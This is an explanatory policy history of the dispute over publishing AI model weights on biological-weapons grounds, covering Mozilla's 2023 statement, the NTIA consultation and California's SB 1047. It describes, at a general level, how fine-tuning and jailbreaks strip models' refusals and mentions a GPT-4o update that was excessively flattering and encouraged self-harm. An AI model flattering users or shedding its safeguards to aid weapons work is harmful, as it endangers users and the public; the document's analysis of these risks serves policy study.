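# Open-source advocates and the biological case for restricting AI model weights, 2023 to 2026

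## Open model weights, biological misuse and the October 2023 statement

Since 2023, biosecurity specialists, AI companies and open-source advocates have argued over whether developers should publish the weights of their most capable AI models. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run and change the model. Bio-risk advocates are the specialists and developers who think biological misuse can justify conditions or limits on release. They fear that a capable enough model could help someone make a biological weapon. Their opponents are a coalition of Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser; Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download; the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; and many allies. The coalition's members dislike limits on open weights but disagree about much else, including how far governments should regulate AI.

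The dispute intensified in a single week at the end of October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order on AI, the British government hosted ministers and companies at a summit on AI safety, and Mozilla published a joint statement defending openness.

### What changes when weights are public

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whereas people can use a closed model only through its developer's service. Many people call open-weight models "open source", but strictly, the term also requires code and information about the training data. Meta's Llama models come with a restrictive licence and without training code, so *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, counts them as open-weight only.

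The difference between open and closed models matters most when a release needs to be reversed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outside testers found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. Later that year it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people went on to download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. OpenAI could not have reversed that release. A hosting site can delete its copy, which deters casual misusers, but copies on private machines remain.

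Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it also can't see how people use the downloaded copies. The operator of a closed model can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and close accounts. It can also put filters around the model, whereas anyone running a downloaded copy of an open model can leave them out. Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on new data) can cheaply remove even the refusals trained into the model itself.

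Open weights substantially benefit people outside the companies that train the models. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most universities, small firms and poorer countries will only work with models that someone else has paid for. If the weights are published, they can adapt a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking, and run it on their own machines without sending patients' records to a third party. They can also inspect the model. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with making independent safety research possible on a system close to the frontier. New companies can build on published weights and compete with the firms that trained the originals. These benefits all depend on the absence of central control, which also makes misuse hard to stop.

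### The biological argument in autumn 2023

Righetti, Lukosiute and Black write in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that biosecurity specialists at first sorted the risks from AI into two groups. Language models such as ChatGPT might "raise the floor" by giving novices access to hazardous knowledge. Biological design tools, trained on data such as DNA or protein sequences, might "raise the ceiling" for experts. The early dispute over open weights was mostly about the first group of risks.

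Gopal, the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues (2023) made the case for restricting weights most directly that October, in *Will Releasing the Weights of Future Large Language Models Grant Widespread Access*. They argued, roughly, that language models are becoming expert tutors in every field, including biology, and that a tutor that makes honest researchers more productive will presumably do the same for malicious ones. Its developer can train it to refuse, but once the weights are public, other people can undo the refusals and nobody can recall the copies. They added that even a very small number of capable, ill-intentioned users would matter, because a single successful release of a pathogen that spreads from person to person can start a pandemic.

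The team tested part of this chain at a hackathon with 17 participants, whose training in biology ranged from college to graduate level. Participants played people who openly wanted to obtain and release a virus that had caused a past pandemic. They questioned two versions of Llama 2, one with Meta's safeguards and one without. The version with safeguards usually refused, while the other gave some participants nearly all the key information, by the team's assessment. No participant got everything needed, though one came very close.

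This shows that safeguards on a published model do not last, but not how much the model helped, because the team had no comparison group working from the internet alone. Comparing a model that answers with one that refuses does not measure biological uplift, the amount by which a model improves a person's ability to carry out harmful biological work. Gopal and colleagues anticipated this objection. They replied that they had never claimed the information was unobtainable elsewhere, and that people use language models for things they could look up because the models save effort, since "ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior". That is plausible, but the study had no control group to test it.

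The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn made this complaint at length in *Propaganda or science* (2023), an essay on the forum LessWrong. 1a3orn argued that evidence for restricting open models on biological grounds must show both that models supply something people cannot easily get from textbooks, videos or a search engine, and that lack of this knowledge is what stops people from making biological weapons. Governments control enriched uranium rather than physics books because knowing how an atomic bomb works is not the main obstacle to building one. If the obstacle in biology is likewise practical, a model that shares knowledge removes very little of it. 1a3orn then followed up every biological citation in a prominent policy paper on open-sourcing AI. Apart from Anthropic's public statements, which rested on data no outsider could see, the evidence was largely one earlier classroom exercise, also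 run without a control group.

The essay also suggested that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had funded much of this work, including the hackathon, had paid for the answer it wanted. Commenters disputed that, and one pointed to research funded by the same foundation that reached the opposite conclusion. The foundation's motives are hard to establish and matter little here. The essay's criticism of the method was sound, and one of the hackathon paper's authors largely accepted it in the comments, agreeing that a search-engine control would have made the study more rigorous and that the study did not establish that existing open models significantly raised the risk. The author stood by the claim about future models.

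Some defenders of openness were also uneasy with their own side's case. One commenter who described himself as pro-open-source said "AI isn't useful for making bioweapons" was ultimately a losing argument, because AI was becoming useful for most things, probably including weapons. He would be persuaded by evidence that AI helps more with weapons than with work in general.

In the autumn of 2023, the argument's steps about safeguards and irreversibility were solid, but its step about expert knowledge was a forecast. Gopal and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that models at the time "arguably have not yet crossed the threshold" at which open release does more harm than good. Nobody had measured whether lack of knowledge was the real bottleneck.

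Their remedy was, on paper, milder than a ban. They proposed making developers who release weights, or fail to secure them, liable for catastrophic damage above a set threshold no matter who causes it, as nuclear plant owners are for accidents. Developers would have to carry insurance, and premiums would rise with a model's biological capability. The team described themselves as makers of open-source software who "profoundly regret these findings".

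### The executive order and the Bletchley summit

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) on 30 October. Its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" shaped much of the later argument. Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (in practice, weights), is useful across many contexts, and performs, or "could be easily modified" to perform, at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to national security or public health. The definition gives three examples of such risks. The first is substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other two are powerful automated cyberattacks and the evasion of human control.

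A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards. Paul Scharre, in a commentary for the Washington think tank CNAS (2023), wrote that the clause about modification was there because others can cheaply train away a model's refusals. The White House had in effect written the second step of the biological argument into a legal definition. It was less clear whether any existing model qualified. The largest Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, met the size threshold, but the hackathon could not show that it lowered any barrier *substantially*.

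The order also required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, but for models trained mainly on biological sequence data it set the threshold at 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousand times lower. Until official testing guidance existed, the reports also had to include any results on whether a model made biological weapons easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use.

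None of this limited the release of weights. Biden told the Commerce Department to consult the public on that question and report within 270 days on the benefits and risks, which led to the federal consultation of 2024. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

The summit opened at Bletchley Park two days after the signing. The British government published the roundtable chairs' summaries as *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). According to one summary, GPT-4 and its equivalents made attacks, including the design of biological or chemical weapons, "slightly easier" for less sophisticated actors. A second roundtable credited open models with transparency and research benefits, but warned that nobody can withdraw one with dangerous capabilities after release. Another, chaired by the British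 government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, advised discussing open and closed release "but not too heatedly".

### Mozilla's statement, claim by claim

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* begins by conceding that openly available models carry risks, because malicious people can abuse them and ill-equipped developers can deploy them. It adds that the same is true of proprietary technology. This may well be right about how often abuse happens. *A Third Way on AI* (2023), a Mozilla blog post from the following week, made the stronger claim that proprietary technologies are "just as likely to be abused". But the bio-risk advocates' point was about what a developer can do once abuse comes to light, which differs a great deal between open and proprietary models.

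The statement's central claim is that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. The history of software supports this, as many readers of public code have found flaws that maintainers then fixed. Fixes are less effective for published weights, because the developer cannot make anyone install the corrected version. A model's knowledge of biology is also not a flaw in the ordinary sense, and outside researchers may discover that a model has too much of it only after the weights are public.

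Scrutiny is still useful for the next model and for closed models. Mark Surman, president of the Mozilla Foundation, told senators in his written submission to the *AI Insight Forum* (2023) that researchers had used open models to develop a way of testing the safety filters of popular closed chatbots, which exposed a possible line of attack. But an attacker can use open models for the same purpose.

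The signatories reject the idea that tight proprietary control is "the only path" to protection from society-scale harm, calling it naive at best and dangerous at worst. Few bio-risk advocates held that view. Gopal and colleagues, for example, had called limits on the spread of weights "necessary — but not sufficient". A reader could fully agree with Mozilla's sentence and still think that some future model should stay closed.

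The warning about concentrated power is stronger. The signatories say that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation can concentrate power in ways that hurt competition and innovation. This worry was concrete in late 2023, when licensing of large models was under discussion. Surman told the Senate that a restrictive licensing regime would make a few dominant companies "AI's gatekeepers". This drawback of restriction remains even if the biological argument is correct, but it does not by itself establish how large a biological risk would be worth accepting to avoid it.

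The statement ends its argument with three aims. The first is to speed up the understanding of AI's capabilities and harms through independent research, which bears directly on biology, where the evidence was poor. The second is to increase public accountability by helping regulators adopt tools for monitoring large AI systems, which may require access for regulators and auditors but not necessarily for everybody. The third is to lower barriers for new companies building responsible AI, which concerns competition.

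The signatories do not mention biology or any other specific threat, which is understandable in a one-page letter. Even so, the best-known defence of open models that autumn did not answer the main argument for restricting them. The following week's blog post came closer, objecting to people who would shut down open-source AI "in response to speculative fears", but this referred to existential risk in general.

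### Who signed, and why they could

The published list has 1,821 signatures. Surman and Mitchell Baker signed from Mozilla, Julien Chaumond and Yacine Jernite from Hugging Face, and Anjney Midha from Andreessen Horowitz. Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau of Meta signed, as did Arthur Mensch, Cedric O and Charles Gorintin of the French developer Mistral. Signatories from civil society included Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Brett Solomon of Access Now. The digital ministers of France and Taiwan also signed. Marietje Schaake of Stanford signed and chaired a roundtable at Bletchley.

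The signatories had different reasons for signing. Meta and Mistral published model weights, Hugging Face hosted them, and investors in young companies had an interest in technology that start-ups could build on without asking a large rival. The civil society groups had spent years trying to hold the same large companies to account, and saw openness as a chance to examine their technology. Signing required no concession from any of them, because the statement did not specify which models developers should release, or when. The signatories said they held "different views on how open source AI should be managed and released". They could also sign while acknowledging the technical problem with open weights. Shayne Longpre of MIT signed, and later wrote with Casper and colleagues the paper that lists irreversible spread among the defining difficulties of open weights.

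Surman's submission to the Senate, dated 8 November, shows how quickly the agreement ended. He wrote that regulation was necessary and that open-source developers should not be exempt from it. He wanted liability shared among everyone from developer to deployer, in proportion to what each could prevent. Gopal and colleagues would have placed liability for a catastrophe on whoever let the weights out. Surman also asked senators not to let "powerful commercial interests" co-opt the word "open", and to treat a small non-profit research group differently from a large technology company that releases models as part of a business strategy. He named no company, but the description fitted Meta, two of whose most senior researchers had signed the statement with him.

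## The 2024 federal consultation on restricting open weights

In February 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, opened the consultation that Biden's executive order had called for. The public had until 27 March to respond to its request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The agency's questions included how the risks of publishing weights compare with those of keeping them private, and whether the government should restrict publication. The agency received 332 written comments (NTIA 2024). Commenters included Mozilla, Hugging Face, Andreessen Horowitz and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a research centre that works on pandemics and biological weapons.

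### Marginal risk

Much of the consultation focused on marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines this as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. The two baselines can give different answers. If an open model explains a laboratory technique no better than a textbook does, it adds almost no risk. If it explains the technique far better, publishing its weights adds a lot of risk when equally capable closed models reliably refuse to help, and much less when anyone can bypass their refusals.

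Two researchers at Princeton and Stanford led the paper, but their co-authors included staff of Hugging Face, Meta, Mozilla's AI company and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group. Mozilla and CDT later told the government to look to "Stanford and Princeton research" that their own colleagues had helped to write. This overlap doesn't discredit the idea, which Johns Hopkins also accepted.

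Kapoor and colleagues broke the assessment into six steps. They tested the steps on one published study for each of seven kinds of misuse. For biology, they chose the 2023 hackathon paper by Gopal, Esvelt and colleagues.

The first step is to identify the threat: who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how. The hackathon paper does this by describing untrained people who obtain and create a pathogen that could cause a pandemic.

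The next step is to assess the risk that exists without open models. In biology, this would mean working out how a lone attacker or a small group might proceed with papers, textbooks and a search engine, and how far they would get. Kapoor and colleagues found no such analysis in the hackathon paper.

The third step covers existing defences. The paper earned partial credit for discussing how few researchers can assemble an influenza virus and how much immunity people already have to past pathogens. It left out controls on buying raw materials and on benchtop DNA synthesisers, which let a laboratory make its own DNA.

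The analyst looks for evidence of marginal risk itself only at the fourth step. The hackathon paper had none by this standard because it included no internet comparison. It also did not examine whether users could get the same help from a closed model by fine-tuning it or by "jailbreaking" it, which means wording requests to get around its refusals.

The fifth step is to assess how easily society could defend itself against any risk the model adds. Gopal and colleagues had proposed liability and insurance, but gave no evidence that these would work, especially against a well-resourced attacker.

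Finally, the analyst should state the uncertainties and assumptions. For biology, these include how fast models will improve and whether someone could fine-tune an existing model to give useful information about *novel* pandemics. Kapoor and colleagues gave the paper no credit here either, which seems harsh, since Gopal and colleagues had openly presented their argument as one about future models.

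Six of the seven studies failed at least one step. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that this did not make the studies wrong, only insufficient on their own to show that open models add risk. In preliminary assessments of two other kinds of misuse, they judged the marginal risk to be low for finding software vulnerabilities automatically and considerable for sexual images altered to show real people without their consent. They made no such assessment for biology, so their paper does not establish whether the biological risk is low. They also acknowledged that the framework cannot determine whether to release a model, because it provides no way to weigh risks against benefits.

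### What the coalition told the government

On 25 March, Mozilla and CDT sent Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo a joint letter with nearly 50 signatories. Mozilla (2024) summarised it in four points: open models benefit society; policy should consider their marginal risk compared with closed models; it should focus on how people use AI rather than on the models; and it should promote openness. None of these points is about biology. The signatories conceded that "there are some situations where openness may exacerbate risks from AI", and they warned against broad export controls on general-purpose models.

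The third point only partly applies to biology. Regulators can supervise a hospital or bank that uses an AI system, but not someone planning an attack with a private copy of a model. Regulators would have to intervene elsewhere, such as when that person buys DNA.

In the same post, Mozilla accused prominent AI companies of citing misuse as cover for "a clear agenda to stifle competition and limit oversight". Companies selling closed models have an incentive to do this, unlike Johns Hopkins, which was not selling a model.

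Mozilla also filed its own, longer comment. According to the summary, Mozilla distinguishes several dimensions of openness and argues that openness helps competition, science and accountability, while badly designed rules could endanger American leadership. The summary does not mention biology; the closest it comes is a promise to answer claims about "unknown unknown" security risks. Mozilla also drew on a meeting about openness at Columbia University. The proceedings, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), restate the six steps and note that current evidence of risk is often lacking.

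Hugging Face discussed misuse at more length. NTIA had asked whether state or non-state actors could use open weights to threaten, among other things, public health. According to Hugging Face's *Response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration Request for Comments*, state attackers do not need open weights and would probably prefer to build their own models. This may be true of rich states, but the biological case for restricting weights had mostly been about individuals and small groups.

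Hugging Face set out three conditions under which attackers who cannot build their own model could pose a greater risk with open weights than with a closed service. The attacker must need a kind of fine-tuning that the service does not offer, the service must be able to recognise malicious content easily, and its safeguards must withstand basic evasion. Biology met these conditions only partly in 2024. An attacker might well want to fine-tune a model on virology papers, but a filter could not easily distinguish an attacker's questions from a student's, and simple tricks often defeated closed models' safeguards. By this reasoning, open weights would add more risk as closed models' safeguards improved.

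Hugging Face ranked non-consensual intimate imagery (sexual images made or shared without the subject's agreement) as "the most serious and pressing risk factor". The evidence supported calling it pressing, because people were already being harmed. But NTIA had asked which risks were most severe and which were most likely, and Hugging Face gave one answer that combined severity with novelty, scale and the difference openness makes. Bio-risk advocates were worried about an event that might be very unlikely but could kill millions, and it is not obvious where such a ranking should place that event.

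Hugging Face's 20-page comment mentions biosecurity once, near the end. It cites "biosecurity in protein design", alongside election systems, as a field where seemingly opposed goals can both benefit from openness. It does not discuss biological weapons, but some of its general advice is still relevant, such as excluding training data that would make misuse easier.

In a separate comment, CDT (2024) wrote that nobody had yet clearly demonstrated a marginal risk from models helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It quoted a 1997 Justice Department report, which found that anyone interested could already get detailed instructions from books and the internet. CDT added that the main obstacles to a biological attack were material and logistical. To support this, it cited Michael Montague, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, who had concluded that malicious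 people with few resources could not produce a biological agent of the kind he studied.

If that is right, governments would do better to watch laboratories and suppliers, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and invest in detecting outbreaks. They could restrict models as well, but these measures are useful either way and also work against attackers who use no AI. CDT's point about published instructions is weaker, because a good enough model might answer questions or help a reader who has made a mistake, which a document cannot do.

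CDT also argued that closed models were less safe than they looked. Researchers had used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove GPT-4's refusals with 340 examples, and the altered model complied with harmful requests 95% of the time. However, CDT acknowledged that only the operator of a closed model can step in after the fact.

### Two studies and a result that was not significant

Two experiments published in January 2024, before the consultation, included the comparison with the internet that the 2023 hackathon lacked. At the research institute RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had teams of researchers play hostile non-state groups planning a biological attack. Some teams could use a language model and others only the internet, and there was no statistically significant difference in the viability of their plans. Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI compared participants with and without GPT-4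 and reported "mild uplifts" that were too small to be statistically significant.

A difference is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one so large. A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect, and it rises with the number of participants or teams and with the size of the effect. A study with low power will often miss a moderate benefit. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* describes the research so far as "small studies". Their results made it unlikely that the models of 2023 gave a very large advantage, but could not show that they gave none.

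The two sides read the results differently. CDT concluded that the models provided information essentially similar to what people could find online, and stressed that OpenAI had seen uplift on only two of its five metrics. Johns Hopkins agreed that the differences were not significant, but pointed out that experts with GPT-4 had scored higher for accuracy on all five planning measures, and took this as a hint that future models might help. The two counts may not refer to the same thing, since Johns Hopkins was writing only about experts' accuracy.

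Each reading goes somewhat too far. CDT treated a failure to detect a difference as evidence of no difference. Johns Hopkins relied on five results that pointed the same way, but all five came from the same participants, so they count for less than five independent results. CDT and Johns Hopkins both accepted that having a good plan is not the same as having a weapon. Neither experiment tested whether anyone could do the laboratory work.

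### The Johns Hopkins case for preparing limits

Johns Hopkins asked NTIA not to judge open models by what they could do at the time. It conceded that existing models did not substantially help with planning biological attacks, but gave three reasons why this offered little reassurance.

The first was that open language models, though behind the best closed ones, were improving quickly. The second was that none of the small studies had tested a model deliberately trained on relevant material such as the virology literature, or language models used together with biological design tools. The third concerned the practical obstacles that CDT had emphasised. Machines could do a growing share of laboratory work, some laboratories let customers run experiments remotely, and language models had shown some ability to direct laboratory robots. A shortage of hands-on skill might therefore protect the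 public less than it had in the past.

The last point matters most because it challenges the strongest part of the coalition's case, though it was still a forecast. Johns Hopkins cited advances in automation but had no measurement of how much they helped a novice, and it called for more empirical research.

Johns Hopkins's most concrete example was Evo, a biological design tool released in early 2024 that can design DNA, RNA and proteins. For safety, Evo's developers had excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes plants, animals and people, from its training data, but they published the weights. Johns Hopkins knew of no technical obstacle to someone with the data training Evo on those viruses at a fraction of the original cost. Within a month of the release, outsiders had fine-tuned Evo on the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses, which infect humans.

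Biologists commonly use these viruses to carry gene therapies, so the project was not sinister in itself. It does not show that the altered model could have designed a dangerous pathogen, but it does show that other people can reverse a developer's decision to leave data out of an open model. This limits the value of the data filtering that Hugging Face recommended, at least where the missing data are public. The developer of a closed model can refuse to allow that fine-tuning.

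CDT had also mentioned Evo but drew a different conclusion. Evo had 7 billion parameters, too few to count as a dual-use foundation model under the executive order. CDT argued that small specialised models could be at least as harmful as large general ones and much harder to contain, so restricting only the large ones would miss much of the danger. Johns Hopkins addressed this problem by applying its recommendations to broad biological design tools as well as language models.

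It proposed a narrow policy, under which the government would concentrate on models that could substantially help someone bring back an extinct or laboratory-held virus with pandemic potential, or create a new pathogen that could start a pandemic. Vaccine developers and other researchers might still need such models, but their need would not justify giving everyone access.

Johns Hopkins suggested using export controls to limit publication. Despite the name, these can cover technical information shared inside the United States, and the government had occasionally used them to stop people from publishing software. Johns Hopkins acknowledged that those earlier attempts were a cautionary tale, legally and practically. It also asked NTIA to consider whether similar models would be available from countries that the United States could not control. It wanted the rules ready in case a sufficiently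 dangerous model appeared, but did not want the Commerce Department to impose controls "today".

Neither Johns Hopkins nor the coalition was asking for a ban on the open models of early 2024, but they disagreed about how much the government should do before it had proof. CDT wanted evidence of marginal risk before any broad restrictions, partly because the First Amendment may protect the publication of weights. Johns Hopkins thought waiting was itself dangerous. A submission from the framework's researchers, published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024), was closer to CDT's position. It said that concern about misuse was warranted but that substantive requirements for developers should rest on substantial empirical evidence.

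### NTIA's answer in July

NTIA published its conclusions in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It adopted marginal risk as its standard and made the test stricter. It counted a risk from open models only if it exceeded the risk from closed models, other technologies and smaller AI models. To justify restricting weights, the risk also had to exceed that from models already published.

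Comparing a model with those already published makes sense for a single decision, because withholding it achieves little if an equivalent is already online. But making the same comparison for each release could allow a series of small increases in risk that add up to a large one. NTIA saw part of this problem, and wrote that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to release another.

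NTIA found that open weights could plausibly make it easier for non-experts to develop biological weapons, through wider access and weaker oversight. It also stated that "no current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift" over information on the internet. The evidence did not support so strong a claim, because the RAND and OpenAI studies had only failed to detect a significant difference. The claim was also hard to reconcile with NTIA's remark in the same chapter that how open models compared with closed ones and search engines "remains unclear". NTIA thought future models might pose a risk if they reasoned better over many steps or were trained on confidential or carefully selected data.

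NTIA's *Public Safety* chapter contains arguments made by both sides. Like CDT, NTIA said that information might not be the highest barrier to making a weapon, since producing the pathogen still takes expertise and equipment. But it treated biological design tools as a separate concern because they might create new information, whereas language models mostly repeat what is already available. It said that sufficiently capable tools of any size deserved attention, and it quoted Johns Hopkins on Evo in an endnote.

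NTIA recommended that the government monitor open models but not restrict them for now. Officials should collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the risks came to substantially outweigh the benefits. An appendix illustrates how this might work for weapons, using a grid that compares the training a person would need, with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to buy. If someone with a master's degree could make a weapon from materials sold without legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either the relevant models or the materials. If making one still required a doctorate and heavily regulated materials, the government would not need to act. The grid combined the two factors commenters had argued over, knowledge and physical access.

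NTIA acknowledged that under its plan, evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after a model's release, because most research examined models that were already out. It proposed testing the leading closed models, on the assumption that open ones would match them within months or years, an interval it called the "policymaking runway". The government would have to notice a dangerous ability in a closed model and act before an open one acquired it, but NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks.

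The agency also did not rule out restricting the publication of weights later. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were appropriate in 2024 or that they never would be. The options it kept open included requiring a license before release, limiting access to approved users, and completely banning the distribution of certain models.

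## The fight over California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, as NTIA was opening its consultation on open weights. He proposed safety duties for anyone who trained a very large model, whether or not they published it. The bill did not ban open weights, but its duties extended to what other people might do with a model, and open-source groups doubted that a developer could meet them after releasing the weights.

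Wiener heavily amended the bill on 15 August, after several of its best-known critics had written to him. Some of their objections were fair criticisms of the earlier text but were out of date two weeks later.

### What the bill required

The final version of California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. No publicly released model had reached 10<sup>26</sup> operations when Wiener wrote to investors in July 2024.

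The first "critical harm" on the bill's list was the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that causes mass casualties. The list also included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and crimes by a model acting with little human oversight, if either caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Any comparably grave harm also counted.

Under the bill, harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. This test was close to marginal risk but used a stricter baseline than NTIA's, because a developer could not point to another covered model that already gave out the same information. According to Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, harm would still count if a model expertly synthesized obscure virology papers to help someone assemble and release a biological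 weapon. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

Under SB 1047, a developer had to secure a covered model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol before training it. The protocol had to explain how the developer's tests accounted for later changes to the model, including fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to replicate the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained that it or a derivative would cause or materially enable such a harm. From 2026, an outside auditor had to check compliance every year.

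California's Attorney General would enforce SB 1047's requirements. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, plus damages.

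SB 1047 set the same duties for developers of open and closed models, but those duties were harder to meet for open models because developers could not count on their safeguards staying in place. If tests showed that a model without its refusals could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer might have been able to sell access to the model but not publish its weights, which was roughly what bio-risk advocates wanted.

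### A stranger fine-tunes a published model

Suppose a company spends $120 million on computing power to train a covered model, then publishes the weights. A stranger spends $50,000 removing its refusals and training it on virology papers, and uses the result to make a weapon that kills many people.

Before the August amendments, SB 1047 placed no duties on an outsider who fine-tuned a company's model using fewer than 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, because that person did not count as a developer. The company remained responsible for the altered copy. According to a July summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), the company's safety protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that it would not produce a model or derivative posing an unreasonable risk.

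Even legislators who defended the bill doubted that a developer could answer for later fine-tuning of its model. *SB 1047* (2024), a June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, used leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. OpenAI's own guidance indicated that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or about one 65-millionth of the original training data. The bill made the developer answer for fine-tuning that used up to nearly a third as much computing power as the original training. "It is not clear that this is possible," the committee wrote, which supports the open-source groups' main complaint better than most of what they wrote themselves.

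After the amendments, the bill still placed no duties on the stranger, though making the weapon was a crime. The company was still responsible, but its duty was now to take reasonable care, the usual standard in negligence law, and it was liable only if its model had materially enabled the harm. Calvin explained that the company would not be liable if the stranger could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. A company that had tested only the version with refusals would have struggled to show reasonable care.

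Under the bill, anyone who fine-tuned another developer's model with at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would also count as a developer. The amendments added a second condition, that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. If 10<sup>26</sup> operations cost $100 million, 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> cost about $30 million, so the new condition would have made little difference until computing became cheaper.

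The final wording counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning both stayed within the limit on operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded the stranger's $50,000 version. The exclusion was probably a drafting error, and the company would still have had to consider such changes in its tests. It also could not have released an original model that posed an unreasonable risk of materially enabling a critical harm.

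The main changes for developers were these:

| Issue | Before 15 August | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Shutdown | Covered models, and derivatives the developer controls | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |
| Becoming a developer by fine-tuning | At least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations | The same, and a cost above $10 million |
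| Reports to the state | Certified under penalty of perjury | No perjury clause |
| Civil penalties for breaching safety duties | Possible without harm | Only for harm or an imminent threat |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency, overseen by a new board |

### Andreessen Horowitz against Wiener

Andreessen Horowitz objected to the whole approach. Its partner Anjney Midha, who had signed Mozilla's 2023 statement, called for "zero liability at the model layer". In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024) wanted governments to pursue malicious users rather than models. He thought it highly unlikely that models would "autonomously go rogue to produce weapons of mass destruction". The biological argument, however, was about a model helping a person who wanted a weapon, which did not require the model to go rogue.

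On 2 August Andreessen Horowitz (2024) sent Wiener a legal letter pointing out that federal law already makes it a crime to create biological weapons, and concluding that a law aimed at AI would bring "little marginal benefit". The amendments did not affect this objection. But the existing laws punish the attacker, and prison may not deter someone prepared to kill thousands of people. The laws also do not require a company to find out whether its model would help such a person before releasing it.

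Andreessen Horowitz's letter was partly a reply to Wiener, who had accused the firm and Y Combinator, another start-up investor, of misleading founders. Y Combinator had claimed that developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) called this "categorically false", since perjury means knowingly lying under oath. He was right, and Andreessen Horowitz accepted that perjury generally requires purposeful conduct. The firm made the narrower, reasonable complaint that executives would have to swear to uncertain forecasts of how much harm a model might do. It argued that the executives' lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, making the certificates less informative. The August amendments removed the perjury clause.

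Both sides overstated their case on start-ups. Wiener wrote that the bill did not apply to them, but it had no such exemption. Few start-ups could afford a $100 million training run, but any that did one would have had the same duties as Google. Andreessen Horowitz replied that even early-stage start-ups routinely had training costs above that threshold. Its evidence was that many had raised more than $100 million, but raising that much is not the same as spending it on computing power for one model.

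The firm also misread the lower threshold. It warned that at least three existing models exceeded 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but that figure applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, and no covered model was publicly available. The firm was also wrong to say that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, because the definition of a developer excluded people who made small changes.

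It feared more broadly that the thresholds would soon catch small companies. More companies might come to spend $100 million on a model, but cheaper computing would bring models of a given size below the dollar threshold. The Assembly committee saw a danger in this, because from 2027 the regulator could change the threshold for computing operations but not the dollar figure. If cheap models turned out to be dangerous, the legislature would have to pass another law.

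The dispute over the shutdown rule was the most evenly balanced of these. Wiener told the investors that the rule applied only to models within a developer's control, and that a recent amendment had made this "crystal clear". Andreessen Horowitz correctly replied that the text set this limit for derivatives but not for covered models. But the bill counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a copy on someone else's computer was arguably already outside the rule. The text supported either reading until August, when Wiener added the same limit for covered models.

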